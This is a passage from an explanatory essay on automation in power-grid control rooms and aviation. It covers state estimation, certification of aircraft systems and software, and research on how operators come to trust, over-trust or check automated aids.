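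Fred Schweppe, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a way round this in 1970. Instead of looking for voltages that match every reading, his state estimator looks for the ones that come closest. The state $x$ is the size and phase angle of the voltage at every point where lines meet, and from it a computer can calculate every flow. In the usual version, the estimator chooses $x$ to minimise

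$$\sum_i \left(\frac{z_i - h_i(x)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

where $z_i$ is the reading of meter $i$, $h_i(x)$ is what that meter would show if the state really were $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the meter's typical error. Accurate meters count for more.

Suppose one line brings power into a substation and two take it out, with no losses. The meters read 100 megawatts in, and 60 and 43 out. These can't all be right, because 60 and 43 make 103. If the meters are equally accurate, the best estimate changes each reading by one megawatt, to 101 in, and 59 and 42 out. With plenty of extra meters, the method can also expose a broken one, because its reading is much further from the estimate than normal error would explain. Schweppe and Handschin (1974), in *Static state estimation in electric power systems*, added wrong information about which switches are open to the list of problems, since it can give the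 program an incorrect model of the network.

American Electric Power built the first experimental state estimator in the United States. The first complete control-centre package from a commercial supplier went into operation at Wisconsin Electric Power in 1978, combining state estimation with tests of possible failures. Operators still hesitated in the early 1980s because, as Vinnakota and Nuthalapati recall, the estimator put a heavy load on the control computer and operators did not want it to slow down their displays.

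Operators could hesitate to rely on the estimator because they could run the grid without it. Today, if it fails, operations at a large grid company nearly stop. Support staff respond day and night to a single failed run, and companies try to keep interruptions under 20 minutes. Some of this dependence arose because computers got faster and because wholesale electricity markets arrived in the 1990s, with market programs that needed the estimator's results. Those changes had little to do with operators coming to trust it.

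### Disconnecting healthy equipment

A state estimator can warn operators that losing a certain line would be dangerous, but if that line fails, they may have only a second or so to respond. For known dangers, engineers install automatic schemes, which North American companies call remedial action schemes, to disconnect a power plant or a line before the trouble spreads. The logic is usually simple. For example, if two specific lines open while a plant is producing more than a set amount, the scheme disconnects a set number of generators.

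Turning off working generators can save the grid. When a power plant loses the lines to its customers, its turbines keep running at full power, but the electricity has nowhere to go. The generators speed up and fall out of step with the rest of the grid, and the resulting surges can trip other lines. Disconnecting some of the generators lets the others stay in step.

The 1965 blackout tested this idea at two hydroelectric plants that faced a similar problem. Engineers at the St. Lawrence plant in New York State had prepared for the loss of the lines to Canada. When the lines out of the plant opened, a scheme automatically tripped 5 of the plant's 16 generators, and the others kept supplying the nearby aluminium works and the city of Plattsburgh throughout the blackout. The Beck plant had no such scheme, because nobody had expected to lose all five northern lines at once. Two plants are a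 small sample, and they differed in other ways, but the comparison illustrates the main weakness of these schemes, which is that they protect only against events that engineers have thought of.

### What operators kept

Operators kept the decisions that allow more time or depend on facts the computer does not have. An everyday example is switching, such as disconnecting a line before a crew repairs it. The operator arranges the steps, which often involve other companies, and a mistake could kill someone. Operators also still take over when automatic generation control suspends itself. Bad data causes this fairly often, according to *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021).

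Restoring a dead grid is much rarer. In 1965 Consolidated Edison followed a plan that dated from 1938, and the last part of the city got power back at 6:58 the next morning. Control panels had no electricity, so staff at one five-acre substation in Brooklyn had to walk round and inspect the switches one by one. They also could not simply reconnect the underground cables, because a cable without enough customers attached can develop a dangerously high voltage. In Somerville, near Boston, operators tried to restart a whole network at once, but the surge of current into cold machines and appliances tripped the relays again, so they had to restore the network in sections. This work would have been difficult to automate because the sensors, motors and communications that automation relies on might also have lost power.

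In an emergency, operators may also have to order customers disconnected before frequency falls far enough to trigger the underfrequency relays. Unlike the relays, operators can weigh which districts should lose power. According to Cassiadoro and colleagues, they have five minutes for severe frequency deviations and thirty for some voltage limits, while other limits require immediate action. A major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms. Some of the most important tasks are so rare that an operator may go an entire career without performing them.

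Operators therefore have to do much of their work in advance. Cassiadoro and colleagues describe a European failure in which a switch opened and split a substation in two. Lines overloaded one after another, and the whole grid separated into two parts within 20 seconds, which left operators no time to work out a response. They could have prevented the separation only by knowing beforehand that the grid was vulnerable to the loss of that switch, and the models engineers use to look for such weaknesses often leave switches out.

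Operators have much more say over tools that advise them than over relays, and they tend to be reluctant to accept new advisory tools. According to Cassiadoro and colleagues, they want a tool that solves a real problem, gives accurate and unambiguous results, is available around the clock and lets them take manual control if it malfunctions. A tool can take many years to get from the first tests to everyday use, and operators may switch it off if it produces too many false alarms.

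Both industries took most of a century to automate, but the delays came at different stages. Automatic landing took 28 years to go from its first demonstration to a passenger flight, mainly because it had to match what a good pilot could already do. Relays had no such standard to meet, and there was hardly any period when operators did the same job by hand. State estimation looks more like aviation. Eight years passed between Schweppe's paper and the first commercial control-centre package, and grid companies took at least another decade to depend on it. Operators could manage without the early estimators, just as pilots could manage without an autopilot in cruise.

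## How is automation shown to be safe enough to certify?

Pilots and grid operators mostly came to rely on automation by using it for years, but a regulator has to decide before that experience exists. By the time the FAA certifies a new airliner, the manufacturer has usually flown it for a few thousand hours. Test flights can't directly show that the design meets the required standard, which is that the worst failures should not happen even once in the working lives of all aircraft of that type. Certification, the regulator's formal finding that a design meets its safety requirements, therefore depends on an argument about how the design could fail.

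### Severity and probability

Engineers first list what would happen if each function of a system stopped working or worked wrongly, then sort the results by severity. The worst class is the catastrophic failure condition, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. The FAA's guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), assigns each class a permitted probability, averaged over all flight hours of the aircraft type. The industry's standard for airborne software, DO-178C, bases how thoroughly developers must check their programs on the same classes.

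| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | Usual software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to cope reliably | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
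| Minor | Slightly more work, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The required level depends on what the system is for. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a program that identifies which lamps a mechanic has connected. The program would need level D to run the cabin lighting and level A to run the emergency lighting.

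The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. That gave a limit of one in ten million for all such faults together. To avoid adding up every possible fault, they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or $10^{-7}/100 = 10^{-9}$. The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982 and has kept the numbers.

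A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 90 million hours in 30 years. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9 percent chance of occurring in that time, which seems a reasonable requirement. But if all hundred conditions were at the limit, the fleet would have about nine accidents on average. The FAA warns that the limits are not accident-rate goals and that meeting them is not sufficient by itself.

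Manufacturers must also show that no single failure, however unlikely, would be catastrophic. They have to assume that any one part can fail on any flight. The FAA makes few exceptions. It can dismiss a failure so physically implausible that any experienced engineer would rule it out, though manufacturers cannot use a probability calculation to show this. It can also accept a single failure that would be catastrophic only in extremely rare conditions, and it considers other well-justified cases individually. The single-failure rule is older than the numerical limits and harder to satisfy with an optimistic estimate.

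### How much testing would be enough?

Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability that it runs for $T$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda T}$. After $T$ hours with no failures, we can ask how high $\lambda$ could be before such a good result would have been only a 5 percent fluke:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

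If a system runs for $T$ hours without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/T$ per hour. A test programme of 3,000 hours without a failure therefore supports a rate of one in a thousand per hour, which is the limit for minor failures. Showing a rate of one in a billion per hour takes three billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying three million hours a year would need 1,000 years to reach that total, with no failures and no changes to the system.

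In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, looked for ways to shorten the testing needed to measure very low failure rates in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Running more copies at once does not shorten it enough. If a system is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, testers would have to run 10,000 copies for 114 years before they could expect a single failure.

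Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar result by another method in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for $T$ hours without failing should believe it has a probability of $T/(T+t)$ of running for another $t$ hours without failing. For another $T$ hours, the probability is only one half. The observer needs other evidence to be more confident than this.

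Testers can instead fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate, but reaching the required reliability this way can take far too long. Butler and Finelli tried the extrapolation with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would make the program reliable enough for an aircraft, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Testers find the common faults early, and the remaining ones rarely cause errors. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

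Cheap computing has since made it practical to simulate far more hours than anyone could fly. Littlewood and Strigini's later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), accepts this but points out that testers then have to trust that the simulator behaves like the real world and that they know the right answer in every case.

### Redundancy

For hardware, engineers get round the limit by multiplying. Suppose that a computer fails once in a million flight hours, and that its backup is already broken, without anyone having noticed, no more than a thousandth of the time. The rate at which the aircraft loses both is

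$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-9}$$

per hour. Engineers can estimate each of the two numbers on the left from tests and service records, even though they could never observe the number on the right. The calculation also shows why hidden faults matter. If nobody checked the backup for years, the second number could be much larger than a thousandth. The FAA therefore prefers equipment that monitors itself, or at least tests itself when the crew switches it on, to inspections at long intervals.

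Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Two computers that share a power supply or a sensor can fail together, and if a manufacturer cannot show that failures are independent, the FAA counts them as one failure. Engineers have to search for common causes, such as a fire, a burst tyre, leaking fluid or a mechanic who makes the same mistake twice. They run duplicate wiring along different routes and supply it from different power sources.

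Separate wiring does not protect against a mistake in the design. If such a mistake had made all three channels of the Trident's landing system compute the same wrong answer, comparing them would not have revealed the error. Some manufacturers therefore use dissimilar computers. The A320 has five main flight-control computers of two types, with different processors and separately written software. On the Boeing 777, each of the three primary flight computers contains three different processors. They run the same program, which Boeing translated into machine code with three different compilers. This protects against a flaw in a processor or a compiler, but not against a mistake in the program.

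Separately written programs do not fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran all of them on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. Versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Separately written versions of a program can fail together because people tend to make similar mistakes, but also because some inputs are harder than others, which matters even if the programmers have nothing in common. Suppose that one input in a thousand is hard, and that each version has a 50 percent chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 1 input in 2,000. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 1 input in 4 million. Instead,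 both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 1 input in 4,000 overall, or a thousand times as often.

Dissimilar software is still worth having, since the experiments found it more reliable than a single version. But no one knows how much credit to give it in a particular aircraft. Butler and Finelli imagine two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. Engineers who tested them for a century would probably never see them fail together, and might wrongly conclude that they do so once in ten billion hours.

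### Software levels and the coverage test

Software does not wear out. Its faults are present from the day it enters service and cause failures when particular inputs trigger them. Engineers can build a safety margin into a wing, and if it survives an extreme load, that is good evidence that it will survive a normal one. They can't build the same kind of margin into a program, which may handle an input of 1,000 correctly and fail at 1,001. Testing every case is usually impossible too. A program that reads just two 32-bit numbers has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible input pairs, which would take almost 600 years to test at a billion a second.

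DO-178C governs how developers write and check aircraft software. The FAA accepts it as a way to show compliance, though a manufacturer may propose another. Level A has 71 objectives, level B 69, level C 62 and level D 26, while level E has none. At level A, someone other than the developer must do the checks for 30 of the objectives.

Many of the objectives concern traceability. For example, thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing by redirecting engine thrust forwards, and deploying them in flight could be disastrous. A requirement might be that they deploy only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled the reverse levers. Developers turn this into detailed requirements that name the signals to read, then into code, and they write tests for each requirement. They must record which code implements each requirement and which tests check it, and be able to trace every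 piece of code back to a requirement. If some code has no requirement, they have to remove it, add the missing requirement or show that the code cannot run by accident. The parameters of a learned system have no such links to requirements, which is one reason Luettig and colleagues find that current standards do not directly apply to machine learning.

The developers then measure how much of the code their tests have run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both ways. Level A adds a stricter requirement, modified condition/decision coverage, in which developers show that each condition in a decision can change its outcome by itself.

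Suppose a programmer has typed "or" instead of "and" in the decision about the thrust reversers.

| Aircraft on the ground? | Levers pulled? | Correct program ("and") | Faulty program ("or") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Deploy | Deploy |
| No | Yes | Do not deploy | Deploy |
| Yes | No | Do not deploy | Deploy |
| No | No | Do not deploy | Do not deploy |

Developers could meet the level B measure with two tests, one with both answers "yes" and one with both "no". These tests produce both possible decisions, but the faulty program passes them. Level A needs three tests of the correct program. The first has both answers "yes", the second has "no" only for the ground, and the third has "no" only for the levers. The developers check that each "no" changes the result. The faulty program fails the second and third tests. In the second, it would deploy the reversers in flight when the pilot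 pulled the levers.

Developers don't need to test the fourth combination, and the number they can skip grows quickly as a decision gains conditions. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but 11 tests are usually enough to meet the level A measure.

None of this helps if the requirement is wrong, because even a perfect score on the coverage test confirms only that the program meets its requirement. In 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw with one main landing gear touching down well before the other. Under the specification its computers followed, the aircraft did not yet count as on the ground, so for about nine seconds they held back the reversers and the wing panels that help the brakes grip. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died.

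The safety analysis also relies on assumptions about pilots. The FAA does not think it feasible to calculate how likely a crew is to make a mistake. Instead, the manufacturer has to show that pilots will notice a warning and can reasonably be expected to respond in time. The analysis then assumes that they do. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA asks for clearer documentation of pilots' response times, as Congress instructed after the two 737 MAX crashes.

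### Changing little at a time

Most new airliners reuse much of older designs, partly because this makes them easier to certify. When a manufacturer modifies a certified aircraft, it must at least check whether the existing safety analysis still holds. It can also cite the service history of a similar system if it lists the differences between the two and explains why the history is still relevant. If a complex system could fail catastrophically, the two systems must be similar in every relevant respect, including how they are installed.

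Service history builds up slowly compared with what is needed to show a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. If a very successful aircraft type flies 300 million hours without a certain failure, the $3/T$ bound is one in 100 million per hour, still ten times too high. Strictly, the count also starts again whenever the software changes, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that in some large programs, after many repairs, the next one is as likely to make things worse as better.

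Small changes are valuable mainly because engineers can examine them thoroughly. This examination works as long as the parts of the system interact simply enough that changing one does not unexpectedly affect another.

### The grid's simpler rule

NERC's standards require power companies to plan and run the grid so that losing any one major element, such as a line, a transformer or a large generator, doesn't cause outages to spread. Engineers call this the N−1 criterion, because a grid with N elements must work with one fewer. Nobody certifies a grid the way the FAA certifies a type of aircraft, because each grid is unique, companies alter it constantly, and its power flows change from hour to hour.

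Suppose two lines connect a power plant to a city and each can carry 600 megawatts. Operators may send only about 600 megawatts over the pair, because if one line fails, the other must carry the whole flow. The five lines out of the Beck plant in 1965 did not meet this standard, since the loss of one tripped the other four.

Planners use computer models to check years ahead that the grid will meet the rule, and control-room programs check again every few minutes using the state estimator's results. After the grid loses an element, operators have to rearrange the flows, typically within 30 minutes, so that the grid could survive another loss.

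Testing the grid against the loss of any single element is much like the rule that no single failure may destroy an aircraft. Aircraft must also meet a limit of one in a billion for combinations of failures, but the grid has no general equivalent. A grid with 10,000 elements has 10,000 single losses to test and nearly 50 million pairs. NERC requires planners to study some pairs that are likely to share a cause, such as two circuits on the same towers. In some of those cases, it lets companies plan to cut off customers.

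Relays have their own standards. On major lines, companies must normally set relays not to trip at loads below 150 percent of the line's rating, which would have ruled out Ontario Hydro's 1965 setting. They must test most relays at least every 6 years, or every 12 if the relay monitors itself. When a relay trips a circuit breaker, its owner has 120 days to determine whether the relay operated correctly.

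A misoperation is a relay's failure to trip when it should, or a trip when it shouldn't. NERC publishes misoperations as a share of all relay operations. The rate fell from close to 10 percent in the early 2010s to roughly 6 or 7 percent in the early 2020s. Most misoperations are unnecessary trips, and incorrect settings are among the most common causes.

A seven percent misoperation rate would be terrible for an airliner's flight controls, but an unnecessary trip usually disconnects only one element of the grid, which can run without it. It is more dangerous for a relay to disconnect a healthy line while other relays are clearing a real fault nearby, because the grid is then two elements short and N−1 no longer guarantees that it will keep running. Still, because misoperations are frequent and mostly harmless, NERC can count them and see whether the rate is improving.

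### Is good practice evidence of safety?

Aviation regulators have no comparable figure for software. DO-178C, as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, gives no guidance on predicting a program's failure rate from data about its development, because available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini objected to the same position in earlier editions, arguing that regulators demanded a very low probability of failure, admitted that nobody could demonstrate it, and then accepted something weaker. Following good practice shows that developers were careful, but it does not show how often their program will fail.

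Littlewood and Strigini calculate how little a good record proves. If a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it takes decades to find out whether the first ten programs were reliable enough to count as successes. In 2011 they complained that the industry had still gathered little evidence about which practices work, including how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

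Defenders of DO-178 argue from the same mathematics that the standard is right not to ask for a rate of one in a billion if nobody can demonstrate it. Some engineers add that requiring a number would only encourage people to deceive themselves. Defenders can also point out that investigators have traced few if any airliner crashes to code that departed from its requirements. The FAA likewise defends its methods by saying that safety in service has been acceptable. This record is good evidence for the whole arrangement of redundancy, trained pilots, maintenance and careful programming, but it does not show how much the coverage test or any other single practice contributes.

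Littlewood and Strigini themselves suggest a better defence in their 2011 article, which is that good practice is evidence that a program may have no faults at all. If an assessor could be 99 percent sure that a program has no fault capable of causing a catastrophe, the chance that it ever causes one would be at most 1 percent, however many hours the fleet flies. That is better than the 9 percent that the limit of one in a billion allows over 30 years, and nobody has to measure a failure rate. But the 99 percent is hard to justify. An assessor who has checked every requirement and every line may well feel that sure, but there is no agreed way to tell whether they should.

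The critics are right about what compliance proves, but regulators would gain little by demanding a number that no one can supply. They can still ask for more evidence where developers can provide it. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommended that developers state explicitly what they claim about a system, since no system is dependable in every respect. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure reliability in at least some cases, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

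Testing is most promising for programs that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could reach the aviation target in about 1.3 years if a program acted once a day and they could check each case in a tenth of a second. This does not help with flight-control programs, which act ten or more times a second.

Designers can also rely less on the software. Draft British guidelines for nuclear power stations in 1991 barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to have a separate safety system as well.

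## How well does operators' trust match what their automation can do?

Operators learn mostly from experience when to watch their automation closely. A pilot can't learn this from the autopilot's certification. Most controlled experiments on how well people judge this used students. The evidence on professionals comes from small samples, and some of it is self-reported.

### How trust forms and falls

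Much of the early work used a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants heated a liquid to the right temperature by running pumps and a heater, which they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. The participants came from universities, not from the control rooms of real plants.

Lee and Moray (1992) put faults into the plant and asked participants to rate their trust as they went along. In their model, trust changes with some delay. Leaving out several terms, it has the form

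$$T_t = a\,T_{t-1} + b\,P_t - c\,F_t$$

where $T_t$ is trust after run $t$, $P_t$ is how well the plant performed, $F_t$ is the size of any fault, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants estimated from the ratings. The constant $a$ carries part of the earlier trust over to the next run. Suppose $a$ were 0.6 and a single fault cut trust by 10 points. Trust would still be 6 points down after the next run and about 2 points down after three, even if the fault never came back.

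Lee's thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes four experiments that measured both operators' trust in an automatic pump controller and their confidence in their own manual control. Operators tended to choose the automatic controller when they trusted it more than themselves. Two operators who trust a controller equally may therefore use it quite differently if one is more confident in manual control.

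Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation Part II*, ran two experiments on a simulated plant. Trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even an error that didn't affect the plant's output. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component, but not to separate components. When people trusted the automation more, they used it more and watched it less. This makes misplaced trust hard to correct, because operators who watch the automation less are less likely to notice its errors.

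Muir and Moray expected trust to rest first on predictability (the machine behaves consistently), then on dependability (it can be counted on), and finally on faith that it will cope with situations nobody has seen yet. According to *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, their results suggested the opposite order. In later experiments with a rebuilt version of the plant, dependability came first. The order is unsettled, but people may well start with some general faith in a machine before they have much evidence about it.

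### Missing what the machine misses

Researchers call it complacency when people check automation less than they should. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulation. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes what appears to be the first of them, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43 who were not airline pilots.

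Each participant had three jobs at once: keeping a moving target centred with a joystick, managing fuel by switching pumps on and off, and catching malfunctions that an automatic system missed. The system monitored four meters and corrected the malfunctions it detected. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. For half of the constant-reliability group, the system detected 14 in every block, and for the other half it detected 9. For everyone else, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block.

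People did much better when the automation's reliability alternated than when it stayed constant. After the fourth block, the alternating-reliability group caught more than 80 percent of what the automation had missed, while the constant-reliability group went on missing far more. When the experimenters switched off the automatic monitoring in the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up with the other group.

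Within that group, whether the automation caught 14 malfunctions or 9 made no significant difference. If people had based their checking on the machine's record, those with the worse machine should have checked more. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form an impression of a machine whose performance never changes and then stop revising it.

The experimenters had told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, so people neglected the meters partly because they were following instructions. When monitoring was their only task, they caught the automation's misses very efficiently at every level of reliability. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended largely on where busy people put their attention. But both groups had the same instructions and workload, so those factors can't explain the difference between the groups.

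### Following an aid that is wrong

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person does something wrong because the aid recommended it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both, and Skitka describes the study in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA.

Eighty undergraduates did a simplified flight task in which they tracked a target, pressed a button as they passed each waypoint, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and said what to do. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on another six. The experimenters warned these students that the aid was imperfect and told them the gauges were always right.

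| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| False instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | No instructions to follow |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

An accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each of the aid's six false instructions. Even so, nearly a quarter of the students with the aid obeyed all six, and only one student resisted them all.

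Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) thought the result should alarm anyone who designs cockpits. But the students with the aid scored better overall. Suppose that an aid is right on a share $r$ of events. On these figures, a student with the aid responds correctly to about 94 percent of the events where it is right and 47 percent of those where it is wrong, compared with about 82 percent for a student without one. The aid improves the total when

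$$0.94\,r + 0.47\,(1-r) > 0.82$$

which works out at $r$ above roughly three-quarters, if people behave the same way at every level of reliability. This counts all errors equally. In an aircraft, shutting down a healthy engine on a false warning could easily outweigh a dozen missed radio calls.

The aid announced 94 percent of events, but the students guessed 81 percent on average. They trusted it too little, judging by these estimates, yet they followed it when it was plainly wrong. Asking operators what they think of a machine may therefore reveal little about whether they will check it.

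Students with ten minutes of practice are a poor substitute for airline crews, who train for years and are responsible for the outcome. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to reduce professional pilots' errors with automation by making some of them accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and such pilots may be more careful in general. Some pilots also remembered seeing instrument readings that confirmed the automation's message, though no such readings had appeared.

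### Bainbridge's argument and the skills of pilots

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued against leaving people to supervise machines. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough, she wrote, so the operator is left with the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. The operator also has to watch for failures, and people are bad at watching for hours when something hardly ever goes wrong. If the machine does fail, the operator must take over in an unusual situation, which requires more skill than normal running. By then, the operator may have hardly used that skill for months or years.

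She added that automation can seem to work well for a while because its first supervisors learned the job by hand, which their successors will not have done. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested the claim about lost skill with 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines. Each pilot flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (breaking off a landing and climbing away) in a full flight simulator with different amounts of automation. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but offered no advice.

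The pilots mostly flew well by hand. During manual arrivals, they left the assigned course only once in 96 assignments. They strayed more than ten knots from the assigned speed in 18 of 96 cases, compared with 4 of 48 with the autopilot, though the difference was not statistically significant. During missed approaches, which are busy, they made speed errors in 12 of 32 cases in one of the two manual conditions. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

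The pilots had more trouble with the mental work that the computer usually does for them. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of the aircraft's position in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work". None of the pilots ever practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight management computer. When they had to do it in the simulator, nearly all could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but they missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. When the same pilots flew manually along a route stored in the computer, their altitude errors on arrival averaged under 1,000 feet. They also had trouble recognising failed instruments after the experimenters secretly disabled the system that announces such failures.

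About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 12 percent when they flew by hand with the flight director and 7 percent when they flew by hand without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more under automation also did worse on the mental tasks. Casner and colleagues think that supervising the automation attentively may help pilots maintain those skills, but the study cannot establish this because it found only a correlation among 16 pilots.

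Bainbridge was therefore right about the mental skills and too pessimistic about the manual ones. A 1971 experiment, which Casner and colleagues took as their starting point, found the same difference between mental and manual skills in people who had stopped flying for four months. Short breaks seem harmless, since Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting loss when they automated one of three simulated flight tasks for ten minutes at a time and then returned it to participants.

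The 747 pilots were the older generation, so their results cannot settle Bainbridge's point about successors. They averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about 27 percent of them in aircraft without a flight management computer, and all had trained heavily on the old navigation equipment. A pilot who has always had the computer may have little of this skill to begin with.

### Controllers who know where a tool is weak

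Air traffic controllers use their automation for years, not just for an afternoon as laboratory participants do. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, watched controllers at work in two British operations rooms and held discussions averaging an hour with 12 of them. The controllers' software predicts the paths of aircraft and warns when two may come too close.

One controller said that at least half of the conflicts a tool pointed out were never real, and that the skill lay in "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another called 90 percent of what a tool did "spot on" and said the rest needed watching. These are impressions, and the controllers may have been describing different tools. But both could be accurate about the same tool, because when real conflicts are rare, even a very accurate tool gives many false alerts. For example, a tool might check 1,000 pairs of aircraft,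 of which 5 are on course for a conflict. If it flags all 5 and also flags 5 of the other 995, it has judged 99.5 percent of the pairs correctly, but half of its warnings are false.

Procter and Rouncefield say that trust has contours, meaning that a controller trusts the same tool more in some situations than in others. Controllers share what they know about a tool in groups called watches, where they sit together, compare tricks and shortcuts, and talk about why a colleague did something in a particular way. The researchers conclude that an imperfect tool can be useful as long as its users can recognise where it is unreliable.

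This picture is more encouraging than the one from the laboratory, and probably fair, because controllers handle heavy traffic safely with imperfect tools. But nobody counted how often controllers dismissed real warnings. A controller who has learned to ignore half of all alerts may be well calibrated or may just be used to ignoring them, and it is hard to tell which until an ignored alert turns out to matter.

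There is less evidence from grid control rooms. *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) reports 15 questionnaire responses from Nordic grid operators. As supply becomes more volatile, the operators have to do more active balancing, and they regard automation as essential. They also worry about stress, the skills they will need and the automation's reliability. Some of their hesitation comes from having had too many tools, or outdated ones, in the past. Svensson's thesis, *Being in Control*, reports a concern similar to Bainbridge's, that more automation will make the work passive and failures harder to handle. The 15 questionnaire responses show what some operators worry about, but not whether they rely on their tools correctly.

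### A hand over the switch

An operator who trusts automation highly may still not trust it enough for the task at hand. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes about 200 hours of tests in which a small two-seat aircraft taxied, took off, cruised and landed by itself, sometimes with a safety pilot on board. The paper compares a person's trust with a threshold that depends on the task's risk and difficulty. When the threshold rises above the person's trust, the person takes over.

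In cruise, the automation flew more smoothly and precisely than the test pilots, and their trust in it grew slowly. Their threshold for trusting it was higher during take-off, when the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the system, and highest during landing. The pilots also accepted larger deliberate oscillations when they flew the aircraft themselves, although they knew the automation could control it more finely.

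On the ground, pilots sometimes took control because the automation accelerated and braked too gently for their taste, not because they doubted its safety. An airline that measured distrust by counting takeovers would count these too.

Only two pilots and three engineers took part, and most of the researchers work for Ribbit, the company developing the system. The participants rated their trust from recordings long after the flights, and based their ratings partly on when they had disengaged the autopilot and where their hands had been. The ratings are therefore not independent evidence that falling trust caused them to disengage it. The hovering hand is better evidence because it is on video, and it suggests that the pilots were careful when a mistake would be most dangerous.

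### Does an explanation help?

Designers often hope that operators will trust a system appropriately if they can see its reasoning. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested this at NASA with 12 airline pilots (*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*). At a simulated ground station, the pilots had to find new airports for six aircraft at a time, under time pressure, while a program recommended where each should land. In some runs the program gave only its recommendation, in others it added the chance of landing at the first attempt, and in others it also gave reasons for that figure.

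Trust was highest when the pilots got the reasons and lowest when they got only the recommendation. Without any explanation, the pilots looked up the weather reports or airport charts behind a recommendation more than 60 percent of the time. This fell to between 28 and 44 percent when they were given the probability, with or without the reasons. Most of the drop came from the probability, since adding the reasons made no real difference to how much they checked.

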